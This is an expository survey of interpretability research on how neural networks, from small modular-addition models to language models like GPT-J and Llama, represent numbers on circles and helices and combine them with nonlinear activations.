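# Nonlinear representations in neural networks that learn arithmetic

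## Why a network might not add along a straight line

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations whose constants, called weights, are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Everything inside it is a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those vectors represent and how the network uses them. Arithmetic has become a popular test case because people know the right answers and several ways to reach them. Since 2022, researchers have analysed networks that add, subtract or count, from small models with a single layer to language models with billions of weights. They have found that many of these networks represent numbers as positions on circles, helices and other curves, and use those positions to compute sums.

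It is odd for a network not to add along a straight line, because addition is about the easiest thing a network can do. A neuron, the network's basic unit, multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation, which it passes through a fixed activation function. ReLU, a common choice, keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero, while tanh maps every total to a value between −1 and 1. If a neuron receives two plain quantities, a and b, with weights of 1 and no bias, its pre-activation is a + b. ReLU leaves that sum unchanged as long as it is not negative. If one weight is −1 instead, the neuron subtracts.

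*Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (Trask, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced a module that works this way. A single neuron with no activation function represents each quantity, and the training method pushes the weights towards −1, 0 and 1. The module added and subtracted with an error of 0.0, on a scale where an untrained network scores 100. A plain linear layer did equally well, but a network with a capped version of ReLU failed on numbers outside its training range. Training can therefore find the straight-line method, at least when the inputs and outputs represent numbers as quantities.

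### Numbers as tokens, answers as scores

Most of the networks in this literature receive numbers as symbols rather than as quantities. A language model processes text that software has cut into pieces called tokens, and a short whole number is often a single token. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies three such models. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, has a token for each number from 0 to 361, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has one for each number from 0 to 999. Each token has a row in a table, called its embedding, which is a vector of several thousand coordinates that are random before training. Nothing in this format places 17 between 16 and 18, so any numerical order in the trained vectors must come from training.

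The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, adds two outputs to this vector. The first comes from an attention step, which brings in information from other positions. The second comes from an MLP, a block of neurons between two weight matrices. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the token with the highest score is the prediction. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) note in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so only the differences between logits matter.

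A prompt such as "37+45=" is a multiple-choice question. If both addends are between 0 and 99, the choices are the 199 whole numbers from 0 to 198. The usual training score gives no credit for a near miss, so when the answer is 82, 81 is as wrong as 12. Most small networks trained only on arithmetic use the same format.

### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

Papers on this subject use "nonlinear" for three different properties, and a representation can have one without the others.

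"Nonlinear" often describes the shape of a representation. In a straight-line representation, a number's size is its position along one direction, so the step from 5 to 6 moves the vector exactly as the step from 50 to 51 does. A Fourier feature instead represents n with two coordinates, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), which place it on a circle. The period T is how far one must count to return to the same point, and the frequency is 1/T. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a point, and the step from 7 to 8 runs in the opposite direction to the step from 2 to 3.

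Circles like these started an argument about the linear representation hypothesis, which is roughly that networks store concepts as directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found weekdays and months on circles inside language models and took this as evidence against the claim that every concept is one-dimensional. Chris Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the hypothesis combined two separate claims, that concepts are one-dimensional and that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by adding their vectors and a stronger presence means a longer vector. He thought the second mattered far more. Engels and colleagues agreed with the distinction in a revision of their paper. Their circles are linear in that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, but nonlinear in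 that this subspace has more than one dimension.

A different question is how two representations combine. Two straight-line representations combine by plain addition. Two circles do not, and period 2 is enough to show it. There the cosine is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so the cosine for the sum should be +1 for 0 + 0 and 1 + 1, and −1 for 0 + 1 and 1 + 0. A purely linear step can only produce a contribution from a plus a contribution from b. For any total of that form, the values at 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 add up to the same amount as the values at 0 + 1 and 1 + 0. Here they add up to 2 and −2, so no linear step will do. For other periods the identity

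cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

makes plain what is missing: products of a coordinate of a with a coordinate of b. The network has to get those products, or some substitute for them, out of its nonlinear parts.

"Nonlinear" can also mean that a linear probe fails. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's internal activity, and a linear probe computes a weighted sum of that activity plus a constant. Circles are not nonlinear in this sense. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) read them from Llama-3.1-8B with two linear probes for each period, one for the cosine and one for the sine.

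*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a case outside arithmetic where linear reading does fail. The researchers trained small recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one token at a time and store it in a single vector, to repeat up to nine tokens. In the smallest networks, each position in the sequence had its own order of magnitude rather than its own direction, a little like the three digits of 0.374 sharing one number. In networks with 48 or 64 coordinates, replacing stored tokens by swapping a linear subspace worked at most 1% of the time, while swapping at the right scale worked 83% and 87% of the time. Networks with 512 or more coordinates did give each position its own subspace. Whether a network's representations can be read linearly therefore has to be checked.

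### A line against four circles

None of this rules out the straight line. Suppose a vector inside the network holds the sum s as a position along one direction, and give each candidate answer c the logit

2cs − c²

If a network represents the sum s along a straight line, it can give each candidate answer c the logit 2cs − c², which is linear in s with weight 2c and bias −c². This logit equals s² − (s − c)², and since s² is the same for every candidate, the candidate nearest to s gets the highest logit. A straight-line representation can therefore be enough to pick the correct answer out of 199.

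The problem is that the right answer's logit is higher than its neighbours' by exactly 1, while the logits reach 198² = 39,204 in size. Shifting all the logits by a constant does not help, because for s = 0 the best and worst candidates still differ by 39,204. Rescaling the weights does not help either, because it changes the margin and this gap in the same proportion. An error of half a unit in s, about a quarter of one per cent of the range, is enough to change the answer to a neighbouring number.

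Now put s on four circles, with the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 that Kantamneni and Tegmark identified in GPT-J, and give candidate c the sum of cos(2π(s − c)/T) over those four periods. Each term equals

cos(2πs/T) · cos(2πc/T) + sin(2πs/T) · sin(2πc/T)

so this is a linear readout too, with fixed weights for each candidate. The right answer scores 4. The table gives its lead over wrong answers at various distances; the last column adds a ten-thousandth of the straight-line logit to the circles.

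| Distance of the wrong answer | Line | Four circles | Circles plus a faint line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 1.00 |

The line separates 20 from 120 very well but 20 from 21 poorly, which is a problem for exact addition because the network must distinguish the correct sum from its neighbours. On the circles, the correct answer scores 4 and its neighbours score 2.88 lower. Within a span of 100, the circles are worst at separating numbers that differ by 10 (or, by symmetry, 90). Three of the four circles return to their starting point at that distance, so only the largest separates the two numbers, by 0.19. That gap is still almost 5% of the top score, whereas on the line the correct answer leads a neighbour by less than 0.003% of the largest logit.

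*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the Llama work by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives 17 as an example. The number sits at 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on period 5, at 7 on period 10 and at 17 on period 100. Goodfire treats it as something of an open question why the model keeps the small circles, since the largest already has a separate place for every number up to 100. It suspects that large circles are imprecise, so that knowing a number is odd helps to tell 17 from 16 and 18. The arithmetic supports that guess. With period 100 alone, the correct number outscores its neighbour by 0.002. Adding period 10 raises the lead to 0.19, and adding periods 5 and 2 raises it to 2.88. Feucht and colleagues also recovered periods 20 and 50 from Llama, which help in the same way with the tens digit. Adding those two to the other four raises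 the smallest lead within a span of 100 from 0.19 to 2.5, on a scale of 6.

At distance 100 all of these circles tie, so 14 and 114 get the same score and something else has to carry overall size. (Llama shows a trace of this: interventions that push its answer towards 14 also make 114 more likely.) A faint line is enough. In the table's last column the line's contribution never reaches 4 in size, yet it separates 14 from 114 by a full point. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted just such a mixture to the models' number vectors. Their "generalized helix" is a weight matrix applied to the list

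a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100

that is, one straight coordinate and four Fourier features. Waves with long periods can do the same job as the line. When Zhou and colleagues gave a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, the problem 15 + 93, the long waves in its logits raised everything in the neighbourhood of 108 and the short ones favoured numbers with the right remainder. The five largest waves together were enough to single out 108.

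It is harder to say whether precision is why language models use circles. In a preliminary test, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, with an R² (the share of variation that the line accounts for) of 0.997. They then added pairs of numbers along the line and counted a success when the result fell closest to the position of the true sum. For sums below 100, this worked less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. A rough calculation explains the line's low accuracy. The numbers 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of 1.6. Two independent errors of that size combine into a typical error of about 2.2, which means the result lands within half a unit of the true sum less than one time in five.

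Kantamneni and Tegmark compare using circles instead of a line to people adding with decimal digits, which also repeat with period 10, instead of with a slide rule. But their test measures only the line that GPT-J learned, which may be imprecise because GPT-J relies on the circles for precision. A network that depended on its line might well learn a more precise one.

Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, without the number embeddings it normally acquires from text. The model developed no visible Fourier features. It reached 94.44% accuracy, compared with 99.74% for the pre-trained version, and its wrong answers were off by no more than 2, as one would expect from a representation that tracks size and little else. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums in which every number was a single token. The periods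 these models learned changed with the random starting point and with the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. Representing numbers on circles makes addition more precise, but the task does not force a network to learn a particular set of circles.

### How a Fourier transform finds a period

Nobody can spot a period of 10 by looking at several thousand coordinates. The standard tool is the discrete Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a list of values follows waves of different periods. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding takes these values for the numbers 0 to 7:

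6, 1, 0, 1, 6, 1, 0, 1

We can test the list 6, 1, 0, 1, 6, 1, 0, 1 for period 4 by multiplying its values by a cosine wave of that period, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, and adding the products, which gives 12. The matching sine wave gives 0, so the strength of period 4, which is the length of the pair (12, 0), is 12. The cosine wave for period 2 alternates between 1 and −1, and gives 6 − 1 + 0 − 1 + 6 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 8. Period 8 gives 0 for both cosine and sine, because each product in the first half of the list cancels one in the second. Period 8/3 also gives 0. The spectrum, a plot of strength against frequency, therefore has peaks at periods 4 and 2 and nothing in between. The transform loses no information, because the list is exactly 2 + 3cos(2πn/4) + cos(2πn/2), where n is the position in the list, starting from 0.

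The list repeats every four steps but is not a pure cosine, so it also contains a faster wave that repeats every two steps, which produces the peak at period 2. Similarly, any pattern that repeats every ten numbers can produce peaks at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. A peak at 5 therefore does not necessarily mean that the network separately uses remainders after division by five.

For whole embeddings the procedure is the same. Fu and colleagues take the vectors for 0 to 999 in the order of the numbers, transform every coordinate as

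F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

where e(n) is the embedding of n, N is 1,000, ν is the frequency and the complex exponential does the work of cosine and sine together. They then add up the squared strengths over all coordinates. The choice of range can matter a good deal. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a clear peak at period 2 in GPT-J with 360 numbers, and lost it with 361.

### Containing a number and using it

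A strong peak in the spectrum of a network's number embeddings does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover the corresponding remainder. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger peak at period 10, but a linear probe could read the last digit from them no better than chance, while it did well on the transformer's. They also proved that a linear probe can recover a remainder only if the spectrum has some strength at that period or at a shorter period that fits into it a whole number of times. Even with a strong peak, the probe can fail because numbers with the same remainder may vary so much in other ways that they overlap with numbers that have different remainders.

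A successful probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that any later layer depends on it. For example, Engels and colleagues cite earlier work in which Michael Hanna's team found that GPT-2 represents the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U-shaped arrangement, but that this arrangement had no causal role in the model's answers.

To show that a network uses a representation, researchers have to interfere with the network. Ablation removes part of the network's activity to see what depends on it. Patching replaces part of the activity with activity recorded on another input, or with values from a fitted formula. Both can show that the answer depends on what the researcher changed, but ablation doesn't show exactly what the removed part contained. Patching with a formula is a more specific test. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for instance, run GPT-J on one sum, replace its vector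 for the first addend with their helix formula's value for a different number, and measure how much the logit of the new correct answer rises. If the formula leaves out something the model needs for addition, the logit rises less than it would have with the real vector.

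## What different activation functions can compute: proofs and matched training runs

Since a neuron only adds up its weighted inputs, the products needed to combine two circles have to come from its activation function. Squaring is the easiest case, because (x + y)² contains the term 2xy. Write w for 2π divided by the period, so that cos(wa) and sin(wa) are the coordinates of a on its circle. If a neuron's pre-activation is cos(wa) + cos(wb), its square contains

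2cos(wa)cos(wb) = cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b))

The first wave on the right depends only on the sum, which is what the network needs. The second depends on the difference, and the squares cos²(wa) and cos²(wb) come along as well. A second neuron can get rid of the difference. If it squares sin(wa) + sin(wb), its cross term is cos(w(a − b)) − cos(w(a + b)), and subtracting its output from the first neuron's gives

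2cos(w(a + b)) + cos(2wa) + cos(2wb)

Two more neurons, which square cos(wa) − cos(wb) and sin(wa) − sin(wb), produce the same expression with the sign of its first term reversed. Subtracting this from the original expression leaves exactly 4cos(w(a + b)). Another four neurons give sin(w(a + b)) in the same way, so eight squaring neurons can add two numbers on a circle without error. A sine is a cosine shifted by a quarter turn, and a minus sign shifts a wave by half a turn, so the eight neurons differ only in their phases, which are the points in the cycle where their waves start.

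### A network with explicit weights

Most proofs in this area are about modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number p, called the modulus. On a clock face, p is 12, and 9 + 5 gives 2. Circles suit the task because a wave with period p/k, for any whole number k, returns to its starting point after p steps.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights for a small network that solves it. Each addend enters as a one-hot vector, which has p coordinates, all of them 0 except for a 1 in the number's own place. A single layer of squaring neurons follows, and then one logit for each of the p possible answers. With one-hot inputs, a neuron simply looks up one weight for a and one for b and adds them. Gromov makes all the weights waves:

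- weight for a: cos(wa + φ₁)
- weight for b: cos(wb + φ₂)
- weight towards answer c: cos(wc + φ₃)

Here w is 2πk/p, the whole number k sets the neuron's frequency, and the phases satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.

Squaring the pre-activation and multiplying by the output weight gives a sum of several waves. One of them is ½cos(w(a + b − c)), in which the phases have cancelled. Every other wave keeps some combination of the phases φ₁ and φ₂. Gromov draws these phases at random for each neuron, so over many neurons the other waves average out to almost nothing while the ½cos(w(a + b − c)) terms add up. Summed over all frequencies, these terms give a high logit to the right answer and a much lower one to every other answer. The result is approximate and improves with width, the number of neurons in the layer, because the extra neurons repeat the same frequencies with new phases and make the cancellation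 more complete.

Gromov then trained networks of the same design with plain gradient descent and AdamW. Their weights were also periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around 0. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than those built from the formula, presumably because training can adjust the phases, which the formula sets randomly.

The formula also covers tasks such as a² + b², because the network can look up a wave in a² as easily as a wave in a. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) later supplied one, along with weights for sums of many terms. These networks seem unable to learn some modular rules. In Gromov's runs, test accuracy on a³ + ab² + b never rose above 1%.

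### ReLU as a rough square

Few practical networks square anything. Gromov found that the same weights work with ReLU if the layer is wider, but could not prove it. A Fourier series shows why they should. For a single wave,

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½cos θ + (2/3π)cos 2θ − (2/15π)cos 4θ + (2/35π)cos 6θ − …

while the square is cos²θ = ½ + ½cos 2θ. Both contain cos 2θ, and this doubling of the angle is what matters. The pre-activation of one of Gromov's neurons is cos A + cos B, with A = wa + φ₁ and B = wb + φ₂, and it equals

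2cos((A − B)/2) · cos((A + B)/2)

For a given pair of addends, the neuron receives the cosine of half the total angle, multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the addends. Doubling the half angle gives the total angle.

ReLU also leaves an error. Its doubled wave has a coefficient of 0.21 instead of 0.5, the undoubled wave ½cos θ is more than twice as strong, and the cos 4θ term is a fifth as strong as the doubled wave. Phases deal with these leftovers. The output weight contains φ₁ + φ₂, which matches the phase of cos 2θ and of no other term, so if the phases are spread evenly, the other terms average to zero. Some analyses of trained networks read this averaging as a form of numerical integration. The stretching factor, whose sign does not matter to the doubled wave, averages to 4/π in size. The contribution that remains per neuron is

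(4/π) · (2/3π) · ½ · cos(w(a + b − c)) = (4/3π²) · cos(w(a + b − c))

or 0.135 times the wanted wave, where squaring gives 0.5.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that, for a prime modulus and any single pair of addends, a ReLU network with random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. The guarantee is weak at realistic widths. If every neuron has the same frequency and p is 113, their inequality requires about 17 billion neurons to guarantee a 99% probability of getting a given sum right. Spreading the neurons evenly over all frequencies lowers the requirement to about 39,000, still far more than the 2,000 in the networks they trained at that modulus.

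An experiment supports the idea that ReLU works because it resembles a square. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons at p = 23, then swapped the activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸ and eˣ, but fell to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, about what guessing would give. ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2, which is odd (it changes sign with x), and |x|/2, which is even. The odd part supplies the ½cos θ term of the series, and the even part supplies all the other terms. He, Wang and colleagues conclude that the network depends only on the even part.

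On this account tanh should do badly, since it is an odd function. Wang and colleagues trained networks with several activation functions, and the tanh networks did generalize very poorly, while those with squares and ReLU did well. But poor generalization after training does not mean that a tanh network cannot do the arithmetic. The weights on one-hot inputs can include a constant that acts as a bias and shifts tanh's input away from zero, where its Taylor expansion includes a squared term.

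Unlike Gromov's network, the one studied by He and colleagues uses the same input weights for both addends, so φ₁ and φ₂ are equal and averaging over phases no longer removes the effect of a − b. With squaring neurons, each frequency's wave keeps a factor of cos²(w(a − b)/2). Summed over all frequencies, the waves produce false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at a + b. The correct answer still has the highest output, but by a smaller margin. A signal that weakens when the addends are far apart on the circle is also typical of the method researchers call Pizza, but not of the one called Clock.

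### Longer sums: sine against ReLU

ReLU is good enough when a network adds only two numbers. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, found a much larger difference between activation functions when a network adds m numbers modulo p. Their networks receive a count of how many times each number appears, so the input doesn't record the numbers' order, and every copy of a number gets the same weight.

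With a sine activation function, two neurons are enough to do this task for every m. If each number s has the weight 2πs/p and the numbers total S, the first neuron's pre-activation is 2πS/p. Its output is sin(2πS/p), which is the same for S and S + p. The second neuron has the same weights and a bias of π/2, so it outputs cos(2πS/p). A linear readout can then give each answer c the logit cos(2π(S − c)/p), which is highest for the correct answer. The network doesn't need to multiply waves, because it sums the inputs linearly before the neurons map the total onto a circle.

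Without biases, the second neuron can add π/(2m) to each of its weights, so that the m shifts sum to the missing π/2. This is also exact, but only for inputs of length m. For a bias-free network that has to handle every length, Huang and Li use (p − 1)/2 neurons, rounded down, and prove an accuracy of at least 1 − 1/p for odd p and 1 − 2/p for even p. The exceptions occur when the total is a multiple of p, because every sine is then zero and all the answers tie. For even p, the same happens when the total leaves a remainder of p/2 on division by p.

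For bias-free ReLU networks, Huang and Li prove that exact addition of m numbers requires a width of at least

(m − p)/(p + 2)

Width has to grow with m even for sequences that contain only 0s and 1s. As the number of 1s rises from 0 to m, the correct answer cycles repeatedly through all p values. Each ReLU neuron can bend the logits at one point along the way, and the logits are linear between bends. If an answer has the highest logit at two points on a linear stretch, it also has the highest logit everywhere between them. Because the correct answer repeats every p totals, a stretch can cover at most p consecutive totals, so longer sums need more neurons to create more stretches.

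The bound does not constrain networks that add two numbers (m = 2), because it is then zero or negative for any p. ReLU networks learn that task well. With p = 97, the bound requires more than one neuron only when m exceeds 196.

A second, more restrictive theorem shows that no bias-free ReLU network can be exact at two lengths that leave different remainders after division by p. Multiplying all the inputs to such a network by a positive factor multiplies all its logits by the same factor, so the top answer never changes. A sequence of five 1s and a sequence of seven 1s are the same input at different scales, so the network gives them the same answer, although the correct answers are 5 and 7.

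Huang and Li compared the activation functions on identical data with matched architectures and training budgets. For sums of a fixed length, they trained networks to add two numbers modulo 307, three modulo 97 and four modulo 53, using AdamW and averaging over three random starts. Sine networks reached a given accuracy at substantially smaller widths and did better on test data. Since the width bound places no restriction on networks adding two numbers, the sine networks' advantage modulo 307 must have another source, such as how easily training finds a rule that generalizes. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the sine networks still did better than the ReLU networks modulo 97, but their test accuracy was lower than under AdamW, while the ReLU networks scored about the same under both. Huang and Li also trained a one-layer transformer to add three numbers modulo 97, and sine needed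 far fewer examples than ReLU or GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU.

For the test of longer sums, every network had 1,024 neurons. The training sequences had 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 or 19 numbers, and the test sequences had up to 811. With at least 8,000 training examples, sine networks without biases had perfect accuracy on the training lengths and essentially perfect accuracy on much longer ones. ReLU networks did poorly even on the training lengths and fell to chance (about 1% for p = 97) on the longer ones. For both kinds, Huang and Li tried seven strengths of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, and reported the best result. Adding a bias to the sine networks made them less sensitive to the strength of weight decay.

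The theorems do not fully explain this collapse. At p = 97 and m = 811, the width bound requires only 8 neurons, and these networks had 1,024. The theorem about two lengths does apply, because the training lengths all leave different remainders, but it guarantees only a few wrong answers, so a network could still be right almost everywhere. It also assumes that the network has no biases, and Huang and Li tried biases only in the sine networks. A fairer test of ReLU on long sums would include biases.

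The existence of a compact solution also doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Huang and Li cite a classic example in which the sign of sin(ax), where only a is adjustable, can match any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably chosen whole numbers. A function this flexible can fit its training data and be useless on other inputs. They avoid this problem by limiting the size of the inputs, and prove that the number of examples a fixed-width sine network needs to generalize, if it fits its training data, grows roughly in proportion to p. Their guarantee for very wide ReLU networks gets exponentially worse as m grows. They attribute this to their method of proof, since trained ReLU networks did far better than the construction behind it.

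### Why a neuron settles on one frequency

Gromov constructed each neuron to have a single frequency. Trained neurons could mix several, but in the network He et al. trained at p = 23, each of the 512 neurons had a single dominant frequency, and the fitted cosines matched the weights almost perfectly.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) explain this in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* using the margin, which is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. They ask which weights maximize the margin when the overall size of the weights is limited. When the neurons square their inputs, these weights give each neuron a single frequency.

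The reason becomes clear if one replaces the margin with the right answer's logit minus the mean logit, summed over all pairs of addends. Each neuron then contributes separately, and so does each frequency within it. A frequency's contribution is proportional to the product of three amplitudes, those of its waves in the weights for a, for b and for the answer. The limit on size, however, applies to the squares of the amplitudes within a neuron, so a neuron contributes more by concentrating on one frequency. If the limit is split equally between two frequencies, each amplitude falls to 0.71 of its former value and each product to 0.35, so the two together contribute only 0.71 of what one would alone. Meeting Gromov's phase condition also maximises the contribution, because any mismatch multiplies it by the cosine of the error.

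The network as a whole, however, does better with several frequencies, because the true margin depends on the closest wrong answer and several frequencies separate neighbours better than one. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer trails the correct one by only 0.0015 when p is 113. If all (p − 1)/2 frequencies contribute equally, every wrong answer trails by slightly more than 1 per frequency on average. He and colleagues measured this at p = 23 by setting the weights of 128 neurons by formula. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and practically zero with all eleven.

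Morwani and colleagues' theorem assumes a width of at least 4(p − 1), or eight neurons for each frequency, the same number as in the exact construction with squares. The theorem also measures the size of the weights by adding up the cubes of the neurons' lengths, whereas ordinary weight decay penalizes squares. So it describes the best solution to a somewhat different problem from the one that training usually solves.

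He and colleagues study how a frequency comes to dominate during training. They assume squaring neurons, small initial weights and training on the full table of p² sums. As long as the weights stay small, the neurons do not affect one another, and the frequencies within a neuron grow independently. For each frequency, let α be the amplitude of the input weights and β that of the output weights. Then

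dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

where D is the gap between the output phase and twice the input phase. Training drives D towards zero, and from then on each frequency grows roughly in proportion to the square of its size. Small head starts become enormous under that rule. If two frequencies start at 1 and 0.8 with their phases aligned, the second has reached only 2.9 when the first reaches 10, and 3.8 when the first reaches 100. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, since the random initial weights decide the winner. For frequencies that start with equal amplitudes, they prove that the one with the smallest phase gap comes to dominate with high probability.

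The two explanations are related, since He and colleagues show that while the weights are small, lowering the usual training loss is nearly the same as raising the averaged margin.

Both begin by describing the weights as waves, whereas Wang and colleagues derive the same kind of competition from the training data alone. For a fixed a, modular addition shifts every b by the same amount, and waves are the patterns that change only in phase when shifted. In a small test at p = 7, about half of 50 GELU neurons developed a dominant frequency, and it was the predicted one in 93% of those. Weight decay acts as a threshold in their account, because a frequency survives only if it grows faster than weight decay shrinks it. When they trained at p = 113 with a tenth of the labels wrong and no weight decay, the network fitted all its training data and got every test sum wrong. Gromov's networks needed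 no weight decay, but they had clean labels, squaring neurons and a different loss, so the threshold may matter only in some set-ups.

With ReLU the competition leaves some residue. The cos 4θ term in the series is a wave at twice the frequency of the wanted one, and He and colleagues did see faint traces at two and three times the main frequency in the output weights. (Their formal result allows only odd multiples there, which conflicts with both the series and their own experiment.)

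A ReLU neuron can also fail to settle on one frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, considers a network with one ReLU neuron, trained on the full table for a prime p of at least 5. Suppose the neuron starts out active only for the pair (0, 0), and its output weight for the correct answer, 0, is lower than its weights for the other answers. Its activity then makes the correct answer less likely, so training reduces that activity to zero. At that point the ReLU passes back no gradient and the weights stop changing. The input weights have one value for the number 0 and a second value for all the others, so they contain all frequencies equally, each with a share of 2/(p − 1), or one eleventh at p = 23.

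Memana proves that an open set of starting points leads to this kind of outcome, so it occurs with positive probability when the initial weights are random. In a second construction, from an appendix drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, the neuron stays active forever and memorizes a single sum, again with a flat spectrum. Smaller initial weights do not rule out these outcomes, because the conditions depend only on how the weights compare with one another. These results are consistent with He and colleagues' proof, since a squaring neuron has no region in which it is inactive.

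With independent Gaussian weights, the chance that a neuron starts with exactly one active pair is 1/C(2p, p), which is 1 in 252 at p = 5 and about 1 in 8 trillion at p = 23. Neurons may also fail in more common ways that this calculation does not cover. The counterexample rules out a theorem that covers every active ReLU neuron, but practically every neuron in a wide network could still have one frequency. Memana leaves open what happens with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU that is positive everywhere, and does not cover optimizers such as Adam.

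### From idealized networks to trained ones

The proofs about training cover only its beginning and assume that the network trains on every sum. When He and colleagues held back a quarter of the table at p = 23, their network first memorized the training sums. It also got around 70% of the held-out sums right, but only because it treats a + b and b + a identically and had trained on those sums in the other order. It failed completely on sums that were new in both orders. By then, each neuron already had a dominant frequency, mixed with noise at other frequencies. Weight decay then slowly removed the noise, and accuracy on the new sums rose long after the network had fitted its training data, a delay called grokking. The equations for small weights do not describe that later stage. They also assume squaring neurons, which He and colleagues found unstable in practice because a few of them tend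 to outgrow the rest.

An explicit set of weights shows that a network could work in a certain way. Gromov's comparison of phases is good evidence that some trained networks do work that way. But two networks can have similar waves in their weights and combine them differently, as networks using the Clock and Pizza algorithms do, so telling them apart requires looking inside each network.

The proofs also depend on sums wrapping around at p. Waves with periods p/k fit modular addition exactly because they repeat every p, and every argument about margins or competing frequencies starts from them. In ordinary addition, 0 and 198 are at opposite ends of the range, and the task does not determine a set of periods. The theorems therefore do not predict which periods a network would learn for ordinary addition, or whether it would use circles.

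## Modular addition in small networks, taken apart

Much of what researchers know about trained networks that add modulo p builds on a study of one small transformer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add modulo 113 for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It has one layer, with four attention heads (attention steps that run in parallel) and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. Its input is three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and its answer comes from the logits at the equals sign.

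The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). To explain this case of grokking, Nanda and colleagues first had to work out what the network had learned.

### From embedding to logits

A Fourier transform of the embeddings showed noticeable strength at only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used only 5 of those. So the embedding places each number on five circles, with frequencies k of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and periods (113/k) between 8.1 and 2.2.

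The attention step and the MLP then combine the coordinates of a and b into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for each frequency, where w is 2πk/113. The final matrices are a linear readout like the one for four circles, so each candidate answer c gets the logit

cos(w(a + b − c))

summed over the five frequencies. If the five had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and its closest rival, 16 places away, would score 2.59.

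The weights themselves support this account. The matrix that leads from the neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten waves in c, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of its size. Each of the ten waves has its own direction in the MLP's output, and the output along that direction should be a wave in a + b. Along the cosine direction for k = 14, it was roughly

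44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

which is very nearly 44 times cos(w(a + b)). Over the ten directions, a single wave in a + b accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variance.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, which is the negative natural log of the probability the network gives to the right answer, averaged over problems. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

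| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Formulas with one frequency each replace 433 of the neurons | 0.00000025 |
| Neurons keep only their waves in a + b | 0.00000006 |
| MLP output keeps only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| MLP output loses the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Logits keep only the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |

Removing the ten directions made the network do worse than random guessing, and keeping only those directions made it do slightly better than before. The loss was already tiny, so the network became more confident without getting more answers right. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

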